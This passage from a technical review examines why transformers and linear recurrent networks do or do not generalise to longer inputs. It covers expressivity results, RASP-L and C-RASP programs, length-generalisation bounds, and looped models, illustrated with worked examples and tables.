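A second theorem helps to explain why Mamba gained little on arithmetic. Multiplying by −1 makes a state alternate between two values, but counting modulo 3 requires a cycle of three, which takes something like a rotation by a third of a turn. That rotation has complex eigenvalues. Mamba's matrices are diagonal with real entries, so no product of them is such a rotation. DeltaNet's matrices can be reflections, and the product of two reflections can be such a rotation.

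For parity, there is strong evidence that limited expressivity caused the failure. The original class provably cannot represent parity, and adding the missing functions removes the failure without extra computation. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) similarly reports that, on simulated Python sessions, DeltaNet with the extended range learned to track permutations and generalised reliably, while transformers failed even when the text revealed the state much more often.

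### Precision and width

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) points out that the proof of the parity theorem assumes exact multiplication. With rounding, Gated DeltaNet, a variant that can also let old information fade, can distinguish strings of even and odd length without negative eigenvalues. This is possible because a state with several components can alternate, whereas a single number would still move in only one direction, since rounding preserves order.

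The paper's experimental results are consistent with this. After training on sequences of 8 to 256 updates, Gated DeltaNet models without negative eigenvalues still tracked variables that repeatedly increased modulo N in sequences of up to 64,000 updates. But on tasks that involved swapping variables, models with negative eigenvalues generalised to roughly ten times the training length, while those without them got worse as soon as sequences exceeded it. In *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a linear recurrent network with negative eigenvalues was nearly perfect at all tested lengths on a state-tracking task, but without them it scored only 0.21 at 64 updates and 0.22 at 128. So negative eigenvalues often help a great deal, but their absence does not prove that a real model lacks coverage.

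Precision also changes what a transformer can represent. The table gives the hierarchy from the same paper, and each row includes the tasks in the rows above it.

| Kind of update | Example | A model that can represent all such tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Write once | x = 4, never changed | Transformer with a fixed number of bits |
| Overwrite | x = 4, later x = 2 | Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues 0 to 1 |
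| Change a variable using its own value | x = x + 5, modulo N | Transformer with about log n bits and idealised attention |
| Swap | x and y exchange values | Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues −1 to 1 |

A transformer thus moves from the first row to the third if its precision grows with the input and its attention is idealised. Idealised attention goes entirely to the highest-scoring positions, whereas real attention always leaves some weight on the others. A theorem about the third row therefore doesn't establish coverage for a transformer that uses 16-bit numbers.

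Width and input format can matter as much as depth. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for connectivity adds n³ blank tokens to the input as working space, where n is the number of nodes in the graph. Its depth formula implies that 32 layers are enough for a graph of 128 nodes, but that graph would need about 2.1 million blank tokens. A 32-layer model that reads only the graph lacks this space, so the construction does not show that the model could solve the problem. A safer test is to put the constructed weights into the actual model and run it.

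### Exact weights that training abandons

Howe (2026), in *The Automaton Underneath*, tested whether the weaker model could represent the right rule, using a linear recurrent network that applies several reflections to its state at each token and then adds a token-dependent vector. The task was to track one of five objects through a sequence of permutations. One permutation moved all five objects in a cycle, which takes at least four reflections.

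With three reflections per token, the network could not learn the task at the training length of 32, where its accuracy was 0.28. This failure is due to expressivity. With four, its accuracy was perfect at position 32 but fell to 0.20, the level of guessing, at position 512. To test whether this second failure had the same cause, Howe wrote down exact weights for the network with four reflections, confirmed that they gave perfect accuracy at every position checked, and continued training from those weights. Accuracy at position 512 then fell to 0.23.

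The added vector caused the failure to generalise. Without it, the network kept perfect accuracy when training started from the exact weights, and reached perfect accuracy from random ones. The full model includes the case where the vector is zero, so removing the vector makes the hypothesis class smaller. Greater expressivity therefore cannot explain the improvement. Howe also set the vector to zero in networks trained with it, which restored generalisation to position 512 in all five runs. These networks had learned the right permutations, but the added vector hid this at long lengths. The remedy was less reliable with more reflections than the task required, and the experiments covered only one small architecture.

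Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, found a similar gap between what a network can represent and what it learns. They studied recurrent networks with diagonal matrices and complex eigenvalues on tasks where every update can be undone. They proved that k layers can track such a task at finite precision if and only if it splits into a chain of k parts, where the order of updates within each part does not matter. Permutations of three objects split into two such parts, one for rotations and one for swaps, so two layers are enough. Yet networks with enough layers often failed to learn tasks in which the order matters.

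### Graph connectivity and the choice of training graphs

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers to predict which pairs of nodes in a graph have a path between them. The training graphs had 20 nodes, with each possible edge present with probability 0.08. On new graphs of this kind, the models got almost every graph entirely right. They got almost none right when the graphs were made of two separate ten-node chains or two cliques (groups in which every node has an edge to every other). Neither more layers nor an extensive search over training settings helped.

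Two layers should be enough for these chains. Let A be the matrix with a 1 for every pair of nodes that share an edge and for every node paired with itself. The entry of Aᵏ for two nodes is positive exactly when a path of at most k edges links them. Attention multiplies three copies of its input, using two to compute the weights and one as the content it averages. The first layer can therefore turn A into A³, the second can turn A³ into A⁹, and L layers can cover distances up to 3ᴸ. The ends of a ten-node chain are nine edges apart, which is the greatest distance two layers can cover.

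Ye and colleagues proved this for a simplified transformer without softmax in its attention. Their proof that 3ᴸ is the maximum also assumes nonnegative weights. In experiments, a standard two-layer transformer had the same limit.

To explain the failure, Ye and colleagues used the fact that the answer should not depend on how the nodes are numbered. In the simplified model, this forces every block of a weight matrix to have the form aI + bJ, where I is the identity matrix and J is a matrix of ones. The I part combines information only along edges and computes the powers of A, so they call it the algorithmic channel. The J part is the heuristic channel. It adds up information from all nodes, whether or not they share edges, and predicts a path between two nodes if both have many edges.

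The heuristic often works on random graphs but fails on the two test sets. In two ten-node cliques, every node has nine edges, so the heuristic predicts paths between the cliques. In two chains, nearly every node has two edges, so the heuristic can't tell whether two nodes are in the same chain.

Early in training, both channels grow because both help with easy pairs. After that, disconnected graphs weaken the heuristic, which predicts paths that do not exist, while connected graphs with distances beyond 3ᴸ strengthen it, because the algorithmic channel cannot cover those distances. With enough of these connected graphs, the model keeps the heuristic.

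Ye and colleagues therefore removed all graphs with distances over nine from the training data, and the same standard two-layer transformer then generalised to the two chains. This also confirms that the standard architecture can represent a solution for the chains, which the theorem about the simplified model did not prove. Leaving a few graphs beyond the limit in the training data did not harm the simplified model, but models trained only on distances well below their limit failed on longer paths.

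Expressivity still matters indirectly. The two-layer model can represent the right answer for every chain in the test, but its algorithmic channel cannot handle the most spread-out graphs in the original training data. The heuristic reduces the training loss on those graphs, but it also affects predictions on graphs that the algorithm could have handled. A test for coverage should therefore check the training distribution as well as the OOD test set.

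### Functions that training cannot find efficiently

Training can also miss a representable function because no small part of the input gives any hint of the answer. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) measures this with the globality degree, the smallest number of input tokens that together give useful information about the answer to someone who already knows how often each token occurs in the input. Information counts as useful if it shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n as the input length n grows. The parity of k particular bits, where k is at most half of all the bits, has a globality of k. Anyone who knows only k − 1 of them still has a 50% chance of guessing right. Parity is in TC⁰, so a function can be easy to represent and still have high globality.

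The main example is the task of telling one cycle of 2n nodes from two cycles of n nodes. Every node has two edges in either case, so counting edges does not help, and any n − 1 edges look the same in both. The globality is therefore at least n. The number of training steps needed grew roughly exponentially with n, and a model with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task for n = 7 within 100,000 steps.

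Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing exactly when the task's globality stays constant as inputs grow. They prove that learning fails for one variant of the cycle task, under an idealised form of gradient descent from random weights. On a task with high globality, a model may therefore fail the test of training on OOD data even though its class contains the right function.

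A scratchpad, which is a chain of thought with steps supplied in training, can reduce the globality. For parity, the model can write the running result after each bit, so each step depends on only two tokens, the previous result and the next bit. For the cycle task, it can write the nodes in order as it follows the cycle. This reduces the globality to 3, and transformers learned the task easily with this scratchpad.

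Yet these models did not generalise to longer walks. Abbe and colleagues trained them on graphs of 24 nodes in which the walk took 6 steps. The models performed perfectly on the training distribution but failed on graphs of the same size in which the walk took 12 steps.

An inductive scratchpad solved this problem by making the model generate each new state from only the question and the latest state. It blocks attention to earlier states and renumbers the positions. On the cycle task, the model generalised from 6 steps to 12. On parity, models trained on up to 30 bits generalised to 50 or 55, depending on the seed. On addition, models generalised from 10 digits to 18 with random spaces between the digits, and from 4 to 26 with a less natural input format.

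The ordinary scratchpad model could in principle have ignored the earlier states too, so its failure on the cycle task is probably due to inductive bias. But renumbering also avoids positions absent from training, and these experiments do not separate that benefit from the benefit of hiding old states.

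## Predicting length generalisation from which rules are short

Coverage alone does not predict what a model will learn, but we can make a prediction if we also assume that training tends to find the shortest rule that fits the data, when rules are written using the model's own operations. A transformer should then generalise to longer inputs if the correct rule has a short program in a language whose operations match a transformer's, and if no shorter program fits the training data.

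### A programming language for transformers

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed the language RASP in 2021 to describe what transformers compute. Every variable is a sequence with one entry per token. A program can apply a function to each position separately, as a transformer's feed-forward networks do, or collect information from earlier positions, as attention does. Programs cannot contain loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

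Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, restricted the language to operations they expected a transformer to learn in a form that works at all lengths. In their version, RASP-L, numbers are small integers. A program may compare two token positions or move forward or back by one position, but may not do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving them. Position vectors that support halving up to position 20 may be useless at position 50. Each line of RASP-L needs at most one transformer layer.

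Their conjecture is that a transformer with near-perfect ID accuracy is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

1. A single transformer can compute the right next token at every length, which is coverage for unlimited lengths.
2. That function has a short RASP-L program.
3. The training data are diverse enough to rule out every shorter program that fails elsewhere.

Zhou and colleagues found short programs for four tasks: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string without repeated symbols. Transformers generalised well to longer inputs on all four. For example, models trained to count on sequences of up to 60 numbers were almost perfect at 150. Zhou and colleagues found no short program for parity, ordinary addition, or copying with repeated symbols. On parity and addition, accuracy was at chance on inputs only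 five tokens longer than those in training.

Changes to the task format also had the predicted effects. A scratchpad that tracks the running parity makes each step a short program, and every run trained on lengths of up to 40 was perfect on 50 bits. On the most-frequent-symbol task, Zhou and colleagues tried a scratchpad that needs a longer program than the task itself, and it made length generalisation worse even though it gave the model more serial steps. An explanation of chain of thought based only on extra computation would not predict this.

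The third condition explains a result on addition. When the model wrote the answer from left to right, it failed on long chains of carried digits, but the same kind of model succeeded after the researchers balanced the lengths of these chains in the training data. Neither the architecture nor the task had changed, so a lack of expressivity cannot explain the original failure.

Another experiment shows why the language has to match the architecture. The task was to decide whether 20 bits were all 1. In training, a 0 could appear only among the first 15 bits, and in the test only among the last five. The lowest-degree polynomial that fits the training data would ignore the last five bits, because they never vary in training. In RASP-L, however, searching the whole input for a 0 takes one line, and ignoring five positions takes extra code. The transformer scored 100% on the test. Zhou and colleagues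 report that networks without attention do not behave this way.

Nobody can fully check the conjecture's third condition in advance, because failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists, and finding the shortest program that fits a training set is probably intractable. Abbe and colleagues also doubt that a transformer will learn a rule just because a short program for it exists. They expect a large transformer with random initial weights to mix many computations chaotically, so the short program may not be easy to find.

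### C-RASP and its guarantee

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, a language precise enough for proofs. A C-RASP program can count earlier positions that have some property, add, subtract and compare the counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not". It can use position only in repeating patterns, such as odd and even, or over short distances.

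Their example is a five-line program that accepts any string containing "ab". The last four columns trace it on the string b, a, a, b.

| Line of the program | b | a | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Count the a's exactly one position back | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Is line 1 at least 1? | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3. Is this symbol b, and is line 2 "yes"? | no | no | no | yes |
| 4. Count the positions so far where line 3 is "yes" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
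| 5. Is line 4 at least 1? | no | no | no | yes |

The answer at the last position is the program's answer. The same five lines work for a string of any length.

Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program computes parity, and that the idealised transformers used in their guarantee cannot copy arbitrary strings or add numbers of arbitrary length. For copying, suppose one person holds the first N symbols of the input and another holds the next N. The second person can compute the transformer's outputs on their half using a message from the first person whose length grows only as log N. But to check whether their half repeats the first, they would need all N of the first person's symbols.

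The guarantee concerns an idealised learner. For each n, it considers transformers with room for n tokens that match the target function on every input of length up to n/2. It chooses one whose penalty R is within 1/n of the lowest possible. R adds up the number of layers and attention heads, the bits of precision, the sizes of the weights and biases, and the sum of

|p₁ᵀKᵀQpⱼ|²

over all layers, heads and positions j. Here pⱼ is the vector that marks position j, and K and Q are the matrices that produce attention scores. Each term measures how strongly position j attends to position 1 because of their positions alone, so the sum discourages accidental attention over distances that training never covers.

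The theorem states that two conditions are equivalent:

- One idealised transformer, which uses position only in repeating patterns or over short distances, computes the target at all lengths.
- R stays bounded as n grows, and from some n onwards the chosen transformers are right on all inputs up to length n.

Every C-RASP program translates into an idealised transformer of this kind. The proof is by elimination. A bounded penalty leaves finitely many algorithms, and each incorrect one makes an error at some finite length. Once the training inputs are long enough to expose all these errors, only correct algorithms remain.

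An obvious objection is that the theorem assumes its conclusion. The learner prefers algorithms with few parts and little long-range use of position, and the theorem guarantees success on the functions that such algorithms compute. The candidate algorithms must also work the same way wherever the input starts in the context. The theorem therefore assumes both a restricted set of candidates and a preference among them. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes the learner this way, as choosing from a restricted class with a regulariser, or penalty, that favours simplicity.

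Huang and colleagues reply that standard training has no such penalty on positions, but that standard initial weights tend to keep this term bounded in wide networks. This gives some support for one part of R, but does not show that gradient descent minimises all of R. A real learner also sees only a sample of the possible inputs. The theorem therefore reduces a question about length generalisation to one about which solutions training tends to find, which has to be tested experimentally.

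The experiments support the prediction well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on lengths up to 50 and tested them on lengths 101 to 150, using eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages. Models generalised on the 13 languages for which they found C-RASP programs and failed on the four that they proved have none. They chose training settings by performance up to length 100, so only the test on lengths 101 to 150 was fully held out. All the problems are in the circuit class TC⁰, and *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) stresses that C-RASP distinguishes successes from failures where TC⁰ does not.

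One of the four failures was on the task of deciding whether the last symbol other than e is b. No C-RASP program can express this rule. A recurrent network such as an LSTM only has to remember one symbol to apply it, and LSTMs did well on all 17 languages.

### How long and how many the training strings must be

The theorem guarantees success once training strings are long enough, but it does not specify the length needed. The length complexity of a language gives this length for programs up to a given size. It is the smallest N such that any two of these programs that behave differently do so on some string of length N or less. A learner that sees every string up to length N could find the right program by elimination.

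Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no computable function bounds N for C-RASP, even when programs nest counting only two levels deep. For an equation such as x·y = z, they write a program that accepts only certain strings in which the numbers of x's, y's and z's solve the equation. The program accepts at least one string exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. If N had a computable bound, one could test all strings up to that length to see whether this program differs from one that rejects everything, and so decide whether any given equation of this kind has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this.

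The bound can be computed for transformers that round numbers to a fixed precision even inside attention. These transformers can count only up to some limit, and N grows exponentially with their size in the worst case. For example, a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can accept exactly the strings with at least 2ᵖ a's. With p = 20, it rejects every string shorter than about a million symbols, so its rule and "always reject" cannot be told apart using shorter training strings.

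Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues offer this as one reason why length generalisation eventually breaks down in practice. It matters for attribution because a model may fail on long inputs only because no training string was long enough to exclude the wrong rule. But N is a worst case over all programs of a given size, and many rules need much shorter strings.

Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, obtained a guarantee from a property of the data. They assume that each answer depends on only k tokens, all within a fixed distance of one another, and that the remaining tokens are random noise. Their idealised attention scores groups of k tokens by content and relative position. If some function in this class has error at most δ at every length, then any function with the lowest training error on lengths L/2 to L has an error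 at length M of at most

η_L · η_M · L · M² · δ

where η measures how much the placement of the relevant tokens changes with length. This learner has no preference for simple functions, so restriction does all the work.

The bound is zero when δ is zero, but otherwise it is very loose. If the group of relevant tokens is equally likely to appear anywhere, η_L is about L. When training uses lengths up to 50 and testing uses length 500, the factor multiplying δ is then about 3 × 10¹¹. A researcher can use the theorem to check whether k and the distance stay constant as inputs grow, but not to estimate an error rate.

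Full parity violates this condition because it depends on every bit. Golowich and colleagues therefore used a sparse version in which marker tokens pick out k bits. They trained on lengths from 20 to 50 and spread out the position numbers so that training covered those used in the test. Models trained with at most eight relevant bits stayed nearly perfect up to length 500, and length generalisation got worse as the number of relevant bits rose.

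Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, add the number of training strings to the calculation. For fixed-precision transformers trained on N random strings of up to K symbols, from an alphabet of s symbols, they prove that with high probability the error at any length of at least K is at most

ρB / (N · a(K))

Here B grows with the sizes of the trained network and of a network that computes the target, and ρ = s/(s − 1). The quantity a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K trials, each with a 1-in-s chance of success. C is a length by which any two different transformers of these sizes must have disagreed. The comparison of two such transformers passes through at most C stages and never returns to an earlier one. Each new symbol has at least a 1-in-s chance of moving the comparison to a later stage, and strings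 that stop too early give no information about the later stages.

Suppose that s = 2 and C = 10. Then a(K) is 1/1,024 for K = 10, 0.59 for K = 20 and almost 1 for K = 40. Doubling the length from 10 to 20 reduces the number of strings needed about 600-fold. Doubling it again reduces the number by less than half, so the total number of tokens increases. The formula lets an investigator roughly divide a token budget between the length of strings and the number of them. It cannot give realistic absolute numbers, because C is enormous for the number formats that real models use.

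Henry and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers on three families of tasks, keeping only runs with perfect training accuracy. Targets that need a larger transformer required more and longer strings, but the size of the trained model had little effect. This fits the simplicity explanation, because the complexity of the rule mattered much more than the size of the hypothesis class.

### Two sorting algorithms in one architecture

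Sorting has a one-line RASP-L program, so under the conjecture, transformers that learn to sort should generalise to longer lists. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) found that whether they do can depend on the random initial weights. They trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer and no positional encoding, to sort lists of 16 different numbers. All the models they compared sorted these lists perfectly.

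To see whether the models had learned the same algorithm, the researchers removed the second attention layer after training. Each model's accuracy either stayed at 100% or fell to about zero. The models that needed both layers generalised almost perfectly to longer lists, and those that needed only the first did not.

When numbers went up to 128 and both layers' initial weights had the same scale, 26 of 100 runs learned the two-layer algorithm. When the second layer's scale was raised from 0.010 to 0.013, all runs did. When the first layer's scale was raised to 0.012, none did. A layer with larger initial weights probably develops useful structure first. The effect of initial scale is a particularly clear case of inductive bias because changing the scale doesn't change the hypothesis class.

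The one-layer algorithm is less accurate when numbers are close together. It fails on runs of consecutive numbers even at the training length, but random lists of 16 almost never contain such runs. With numbers up to 256, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list falls from 15 in lists of 16 to 2 in lists of 128. The weakness therefore greatly reduces accuracy on long lists, even though it has almost no effect on ID accuracy.

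A simpler algorithm can generalise better than a more complex one. This happened when the task was to find the smallest number, where models that used only the first attention layer did better. The two-layer solution performed poorly when many numbers were close to the minimum, which is more common in longer lists. Counting layers is therefore a poor way to predict which solution will extend to longer lists. The sorting failure also depended on having a single head per layer. With two heads, all the two-layer models extended to longer lists, whichever solution they had learned.

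### Positional encodings as inductive biases

Chang and Bisk (2025), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, tested whether transformers can count more items than they saw in training. Teaching the order of the number words alone did not help, so in the "shifted start" task the model counts on from a given number. It then sees all the number words in training without seeing a large number of items. In other tasks, the model counts modulo 10 or keeps separate counts of ten symbols. The table gives ID and OOD accuracy for four-layer models, in per cent.

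| Positional encoding | Shifted start | Modulo 10 | Separate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 46.1 | 11.8 / 11.8 | 99.7 / 100 |
| Fixed sine waves | 100 / 48.6 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Learned vector for each position | 100 / 51.9 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Rotary (attention depends on distance) | 100 / 98.9 | 11.8 / 11.8 | 99.7 / 52.5 |
| One number for each position | 100 / 83.8 | 100 / 12.1 | 99.4 / 98.2 |

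Rotary encoding was best on the shifted start and worst on separate counts, although every encoding was nearly perfect ID on both tasks. No single ranking of the encodings by power could produce this pattern, and Chang and Bisk conclude that different encodings provide different inductive biases. The results for counting modulo 10 are harder to interpret because models with rotary encoding or none also failed ID, so they either could not represent the rule or could not find it. Their failure is consistent with Huang and colleagues' result that a C-RASP program for recognising strings of even length needs repeating positional patterns.

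These figures are the best of five runs, each at its best checkpoint, so typical runs may do worse. Changing the encoding can also change the hypothesis class. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) proves that an attention head that scores positions by distance, with one distance scoring highest, cannot follow an offset that grows with the input. If the training lengths have no upper limit, such a head cannot be fully accurate even in training.

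Chang and Bisk question whether RASP should treat counting as a basic operation, since one- and two-layer transformers often failed to extend counting beyond what they saw in training. Their results do not contradict the C-RASP theorem, because the theorem assumes a fixed alphabet and unlimited counting needs ever more number words. But they suggest that an operation can take one line of RASP and still be hard to learn.

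### Why parity is hard to learn

Since parity is in TC⁰, circuit limits do not explain why parity is so hard for transformers. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) offer an explanation based on sensitivity, the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped on their own. Flipping any bit changes the parity, while flipping one bit changes the majority only when the vote is very close. On random strings of 101 bits, the average sensitivity is 101 for parity and about 8 for majority.

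Hahn and Rofin proved that a transformer computing a highly sensitive function must lie in a steep minimum of the loss, where small changes to the weights greatly increase the error. Attention tends to average over many positions, so flipping one of n bits changes the average by only about 1/n. Later layers have to amplify this difference enough to reverse the answer, which also amplifies small errors in the weights. In experiments, the loss landscape grew steeper with input length for parity but hardly changed for majority.

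According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), transformers that compute highly sensitive functions such as parity occupy only a small volume of parameter space. Training is therefore less likely to reach them and may easily leave them if it does. Training is thus biased against parity even though transformers can express it. A scratchpad that records the running parity avoids the problem because no single step is highly sensitive.

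### What a failed prediction would count against

C-RASP predicts length generalisation well, but this alone does not favour inductive bias over expressivity as the explanation. Transformers may fail on a task with no C-RASP program for either reason, and training the same architecture on the test lengths as well can help to tell which. Huang and colleagues note that transformers can easily copy long strings but often fail to generalise to them from short ones, so the failure on copying appears to come from inductive bias. Training on the test lengths is less informative for parity, because transformers often cannot fit even the training data beyond some length.

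If a task has a short program and varied training data rules out shorter shortcuts, but most runs still fail on longer inputs, this would count against the claim that training prefers short programs. It would not count against expressivity unless the actual model was too small to run the program. The single-head sorting models come close to this case, because 74 of 100 runs learned the algorithm that does not extend. However, lists with small gaps were rare in their training data, so it is doubtful that the third condition of the conjecture was met.

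The prediction would fail in the opposite way if a transformer generalised far beyond its training lengths on a task that provably has no C-RASP program. This would count against C-RASP as the right description of what transformers learn. Success at two or three times the training length would be only weak evidence against C-RASP, because the theorem does not rule it out. If adding layers were enough for transformers to generalise on such tasks, that would favour an explanation based on serial computation.

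The prediction also changes with the architecture. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) allows a program to repeat one RASP-L step as many times as the input requires, and gives such programs for parity, addition and copying. If length generalisation depends on having a short program, looped models should generalise to longer inputs on these tasks, where ordinary transformers fail. In the paper's experiments, they did better than the baselines.

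## How repeating a computation changes the set of functions a model can learn

More passes give a looped model more serial steps, but they also require the whole computation to be one function applied repeatedly to its own output, and many functions do not have that form. Xue and colleagues, whose cycle task was the basis of the five-number example, worked out how this affects OOD performance in settings simple enough to solve exactly. They write k for the number of repetitions, which is L in the notation (k⊗L).

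### A cycle with one step missing

Suppose the true rule sends 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 back to 0. The training data contain the first two of these mappings, and the test input is 2. The model applies a learned function f k times, where f can be any function from {0, 1, 2} to itself, so its hypothesis class is the set of kth powers of such functions.

With k = 1 the class contains all 27 functions. Three of them fit the training data, and they send 2 to 0 (correctly), to 1 or to 2. With k = 4 only 12 different functions are left:

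| What f does | Number of such f | What four applications do | New functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves all three numbers round a cycle | 2 | The same as f | 2 |
| Leaves everything in place, or swaps two numbers | 4 | Leave everything in place | 1 |
| Sends everything to one number in one or two steps | 9 | Send everything to that number | 3 |
| Leaves two numbers in place and sends the third to one of them | 6 | The same as f | 6 |
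| Swaps two numbers and sends the third to one of them | 6 | The same as some f in the row above | 0 |

The true rule is among the 12 functions, because four steps around a cycle of three end in the same place as one step. The other two functions that fit the data are not among them, so with four repetitions the learner can fit the data only by learning the true rule.

Other values of k give very different results:

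| k | Functions in the class | Where ID-optimal functions send 2 | ID error | OOD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 0, 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 21 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| 6 | 10 | 1 or 2 | ½ | 1 |

Restricting the set of functions a model can learn helps only if the set still contains the target. At k = 3, the only function left is wrong but fits the training data perfectly, so ID accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. At k = 6, no function in the set fits the training data, and the high ID error makes the problem obvious. At k = 5, two candidates remain, and the learner's preference between them determines which one it learns.

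The pattern holds for a cycle of any length n. If f acts on n numbers, n − 1 applications are enough to bring every number onto one of f's cycles, so repeating f that many times cannot produce a function with a long tail leading into a cycle. A function that fits the training data but sends the held-out number t places along the true cycle has a tail of t − 1 numbers. For k ≥ n − 1 the tail can have at most one number, so t is 1 (the true rule) or 2 (a rule that skips one number).

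The other fact is that repeating a cycle of length m k times splits it into gcd(k, m) separate cycles, where gcd is the greatest common divisor. The true rule is a single cycle of length n, so it is a kth power only if gcd(k, n) = 1. The skipping rule has a cycle of length n − 1 and is a kth power only if gcd(k, n − 1) = 1. The true rule is therefore the only ID-optimal solution whenever

k ≥ n − 1, gcd(k, n) = 1 and gcd(k, n − 1) > 1.

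On the five numbers used earlier, k = 4, 6 and 8 leave only the true rule, k = 5 leaves only the skipping rule, k = 7 leaves both, and k = 10 leaves neither.

Xue and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.2 that these conditions can hold for almost every k. For any ε > 0, there is a cycle length n such that the true rule is the only ID-optimal solution for at least a fraction 1 − ε of all k ≥ n − 1. They choose a large prime n for which n − 1 has many small prime factors, so few values of k are multiples of n and most share a factor with n − 1.

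"Almost every" requires very long cycles, however. For prime n the exact fraction is

(1 − 1/n)(1 − φ(n − 1)/(n − 1)),

where φ(m) counts the numbers from 1 to m that have no factor in common with m. This gives 33% for n = 3, 57% for n = 7 and 71% for n = 31. To reach 90%, n needs roughly a hundred digits, and k has to be at least n − 1. The theorem proves that repetition can remove every wrong solution, but it doesn't suggest that a few dozen loops usually will.

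The result also depends on the model applying f exactly k times. A model that may stop after any number of steps up to k can stop after one, so it can again compute all 27 functions.

### Regression with a fixed number of steps

Repetition can also improve OOD performance when there is already only one ID-optimal solution, by changing what that solution is. Xue and colleagues show this for in-context regression, in which a model has to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. Each example pairs a vector x of d random numbers with y = β·x, where the coefficients β are different in every prompt. The scale γ is the variance of the numbers in x. Each training prompt has one of two scales, such as 1 and 3, and test prompts have another.

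The model is a linear transformer, which leaves out the softmax that normally turns attention scores into weights adding up to 1. It starts with an estimate of zero and writes a new estimate on each pass. Xue and colleagues assume unlimited examples in each prompt and weight matrices that can be diagonalised together, so each coefficient can be treated separately. If s is the current estimate of one coefficient β, a pass computes

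s_new = s − ηγ(ωs − β).

The model learns η and ω and uses the same values on every pass. It does not receive β, but it can compute γβ by averaging x times y over the examples. With ω = 1, the passes perform ordinary gradient descent with step size η.

Each pass multiplies the distance between s and β/ω by 1 − ηωγ. After k passes from zero, the fraction of β still missing is

p(γ) = 1 − [1 − (1 − ηωγ)ᵏ] / ω.

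This is called a residual polynomial. It has degree k in γ, and the expected squared error over all d coefficients is d·p(γ)².

For zero training loss, p has to vanish at both training scales γ₁ and γ₂, so (1 − ηωγ)ᵏ must equal 1 − ω at both. The two values of 1 − ηωγ can't be equal unless ηω = 0, which does not fit the data. If k is even, they can instead be equal in size and opposite in sign. Writing a for the average of the training scales and b for half their difference, this requires ηω = 1/a and ω = 1 − (b/a)ᵏ. Substituting these values gives

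OOD loss = d · [((a − γ)ᵏ − bᵏ) / (aᵏ − bᵏ)]².

So every even k fits the training data perfectly, with exactly one solution. An odd k can't fit both scales, because two different real numbers never have the same odd power. With training scales 1 and 3, a is 2 and b is 1, and the loss per coefficient is:

| Test scale γ | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0039 | 0.000015 |
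| 3.5 | 0.17 | 0.073 | 0.0093 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 28.4 | 662 |

Always answering zero would give a loss of 1. Although the ID loss is zero throughout, extra steps reduce the OOD loss when γ is below 4 and greatly increase it when γ is above 4. Xue and colleagues' Theorem 3.3 covers only test scales between 0 and γ₁ + γ₂, which is 4 here. The limit comes from gradient descent, because each pass multiplies the estimate's distance from β/ω by 1 − γ/2. Above γ = 4, this factor has an absolute value greater than 1, so the estimate moves further away with every step.

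The number of learned parameters is the same for every k, but the ID-optimal solution moves towards gradient descent as k grows. In the example, ω is 0.75 at k = 2, 0.94 at k = 4 and 0.996 at k = 8. Xue and colleagues describe this as a stronger inductive bias, and the data don't require a general algorithm. But greater expressivity also explains part of the change. At k = 2, p is a quadratic, so it can't be zero at all three scales (1, 2.5 and 3), and no function in the two-step class is right at all of them. More steps give a polynomial of higher degree, which can stay closer to zero across the whole range.

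### What untied layers can do with the same problem

The comparison so far varies the number of steps but keeps their weights tied. *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) also considers layers with separate weights. When inputs have the same scale in every direction, layer i in the paper's restricted version of linear attention multiplies the remaining error by 1 − aᵢγ, where aᵢ is a learned number.

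A model with four untied layers, trained at scales 1 and 3, can reach zero training loss with only two of them. With a₁ = 1 the first layer removes all error at scale 1, and with a₂ = ⅓ the second removes all error at scale 3. The training loss is then zero for any values of a₃ and a₄, so the training data can't be used to choose between them. These values still affect the loss at other scales. At scale 2.5, the model is exactly right if both are 0.4, but its loss is 20,736 per coefficient if both are 10.

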